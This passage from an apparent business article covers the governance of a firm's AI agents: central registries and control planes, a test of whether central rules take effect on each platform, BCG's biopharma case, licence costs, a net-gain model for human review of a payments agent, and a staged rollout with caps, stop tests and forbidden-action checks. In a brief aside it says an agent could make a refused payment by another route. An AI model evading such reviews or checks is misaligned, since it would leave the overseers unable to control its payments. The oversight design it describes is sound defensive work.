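Centralisation brings its own risks. Someone who takes over the control plane's administrator account could loosen the rules for every agent at once, and an outage could halt them all. A central team also knows less about the work. For example, it wouldn't know that a certain timber supplier always sends two similar but genuine invoices a month.

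These objections apply more to central enforcement than to a central registry. The firm needs one registry, one system of identities and one place to order agents to stop. The people who understand payments should write the payment rules, and the check that enforces them should run next to the bank connection. BCG's position is close to this, since it says no off-the-shelf product does everything and expects companies to combine several.

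It is still disputed whether a rule set centrally takes effect on every platform, but the firm can easily test this. It could centrally forbid one harmless action, such as writing to a test file, and have an agent on each platform attempt it every minute. If one platform blocks the action after two minutes and another still allows it the next day, the second isn't under central control, even if the screen shows that it is.

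### A biopharma company's control plane

BCG describes a large, unnamed biopharma company that tried this. The company had hundreds of agents, and each platform's team governed its own agents. Teams duplicated one another's work and applied inconsistent standards, and nobody could see what the agents cost in total.

A small team under the head of enterprise architecture drew up a 12-month plan. The team started with the most critical platforms, whose teams were also the most resistant to central control, and brought in their engineers to help design the controls. Together they built templates for new agents, which BCG calls golden paths. The templates already include an identity, registration and monitoring, so a developer adds only the agent's task. BCG says this cut setup time from weeks to a day.

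Platform teams kept working independently and reinventing standards that they should have shared. BCG blames this kind of friction on the lack of a central team with real authority. It calls adoption the hardest part of any such project and warns that, without training and incentives, a company may build a control plane that nobody uses.

BCG doesn't say how many incidents there were before or after the control plane was introduced, so the case isn't evidence that it made the company safer. The account of the difficulties is more useful, partly because it matches Microsoft's experience with its own agents. A manager there found the technology easier than getting different teams to act on the same facts. IBM's study names its case, Banco do Brasil, but lists only benefits and gives no figures for them.

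### What the controls cost

At the launch price of $15 per user per month, Agent 365 licences for all 20,000 employees would cost the payments firm $3.6 million a year. If only 4,000 of them managed, sponsored or used agents, the firm would pay $720,000 a year. Microsoft also includes Agent 365 in its Microsoft 365 E7 package, so a firm that buys the package does not pay for Agent 365 separately.

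The licence comes to $180 per person per year. At $40 an hour for an employee's time, each licensed person would have to save four and a half hours a year to cover it. Someone who uses an agent daily should manage that easily, but someone who tried it twice would struggle to. The licence price also excludes staff. A central team of ten at $150,000 each would add $1.5 million a year, and the firm would also have to pay any reviewers and cover the cost of connecting old systems.

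### Whether the agent saves more than it loses

The licence matters less than whether an agent is worth running, and how much human review it should have. For the payments agent, the firm can work this out in minutes per payment:

net gain = time saved − review time − time lost on good payments refused − expected loss from errors let through

To include losses, the firm converts money into clerks' time. If a wrong payment loses $1,500 and a clerk costs $40 an hour, each wrong payment is worth 37.5 hours, or 2,250 minutes. The other assumptions are:

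- Paying an invoice by hand takes 15 minutes, and the agent saves all of it.
- A review takes 2 minutes.
- Clerks catch 60% of the wrong payments they see and refuse 5% of the good ones.
- Sorting out a good payment that a clerk refused takes 30 minutes.
- When clerks review a tenth of the payments, the rules choose which 100 they see, and these contain 6 of the day's 10 wrong payments.

With full review, for example, 4 of the 10 wrong payments get through. At 2,250 minutes per wrong payment, this adds an average of 4 × 2,250 / 1,000 = 9 minutes to each of the 1,000 payments.

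| Minutes per payment | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Review time | 0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Good payments refused | 0 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Errors let through | −22.5 | −9.0 | −14.4 |
| **Net gain** | **−7.5** | **+2.5** | **+0.3** |

Without review, this agent loses money while appearing to save 250 hours of work a day.

Full review is the best option here, but two of the assumptions favour it. The first is that clerks stay equally careful when they check ten times as many payments. If their catch rate under full review fell from 60% to below about 50%, reviewing only the selected tenth would be better. The second is that the firm never recovers any money from wrong payments. If it recovered two thirds of each one, the net gain would be 7.5 minutes with no review, 8.5 with full review and 9.9 with review of the selected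 tenth. Full review is better than reviewing the tenth only when the firm loses more than about $870 per wrong payment.

Selecting payments for review more accurately helps more than either change in staffing. If the tenth of payments that clerks review includes 8 of the 10 wrong ones, the net gain rises from 0.3 to 3.0 minutes. This is more than the gain from full review, which requires clerks to read ten times as many payments.

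The calculation assumes that clerks who pay invoices by hand make no mistakes. If they get 3 payments in 1,000 wrong, the agent's credit should be 6.75 minutes higher in every column. The calculation also leaves out rare disasters, so the firm needs its daily cap whatever level of review it chooses.

Saving 2.5 minutes on each of 250,000 payments a year is worth about $420,000. The firm would need about nine agents this useful to pay for 20,000 licences. If it recovered two thirds of the losses and reviewed a tenth of the payments, the gain would be about $1.6 million, and two or three such agents would cover the licences. A firm can't tell which case applies to it unless it has measured its error rate and its recoveries.

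### An order for the rollout

A firm can apply one rule from the first day. IBM's study recommends that no agent go live unless it is registered, it has an owner, and staff can observe and stop it. This doesn't fix the agents already running, but it keeps the firm from adding more that lack these controls.

The payments firm could do the rest in this order. The pass marks are examples, and the board should set its own before each stage begins.

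| Stage | What the firm does | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | Puts one executive in charge, with power over IT, security and business units on this subject | She has settled a real dispute between two departments, and both complied |
| 2. Search | Builds the registry and confirms owners | A thorough search of one department finds at least 90% of its agents already listed |
| 3. Caps and stops | Limits every agent that can move money or delete data | A deputy stops each one at night within 15 minutes, and nothing keeps running |
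| 4. Full limits on one agent | Installs the outside check for payments | The check refuses forbidden payments by every known route, and the log matches the bank statement for a month |
| 5. Review | Trains reviewers and sets the queue | Clerks catch at least 60 of 100 planted errors, and the net gain is above zero |
| 6. A second department | Repeats stages 4 and 5 on a different platform | People who did not build the controls run the tests and get similar results |
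| 7. Everyone else | Offers a standard template for new agents | Approval of a low-risk agent takes less than a week, and searches find fewer unlisted agents each quarter |

Caps come before detailed rules because they are quick to set and limit the damage while the slower work goes on. The outside check comes before reviewer training because a clerk's refusal does not stop a payment if the agent can make it by another route. The firm should consider relaxing approval only after stage 5, and only as an agent proves reliable.

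A firm should first apply controls to the agents that can do the most damage, since those need them soonest. IBM recommends starting with one high-risk area, and BCG's biopharma company started with its most resistant platforms. A harmless agent, such as one that books meeting rooms, would pass every test and teach the firm little. New agents, however, should begin with work where mistakes do little harm.

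Some stages will fail, so the firm should decide beforehand how to respond. If clerks catch only 35 of 100 planted errors at stage 5, the firm can shorten the queue, improve the screen or take the riskiest payments away from the agent, but it shouldn't lower the pass mark to 35. If stage 7 fails because approval still takes a month, the central team has become the obstacle, and more staff will bypass it.

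Even an agent that passes its tests may fail them after its model is replaced. IBM's study puts the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months. With 500 agents, the firm would have about 36 model changes a month if they were spread evenly, and each one can alter how an agent behaves. The firm will have to automate the forbidden-action tests and save its clerks' time for retesting the few agents that could cause serious losses.
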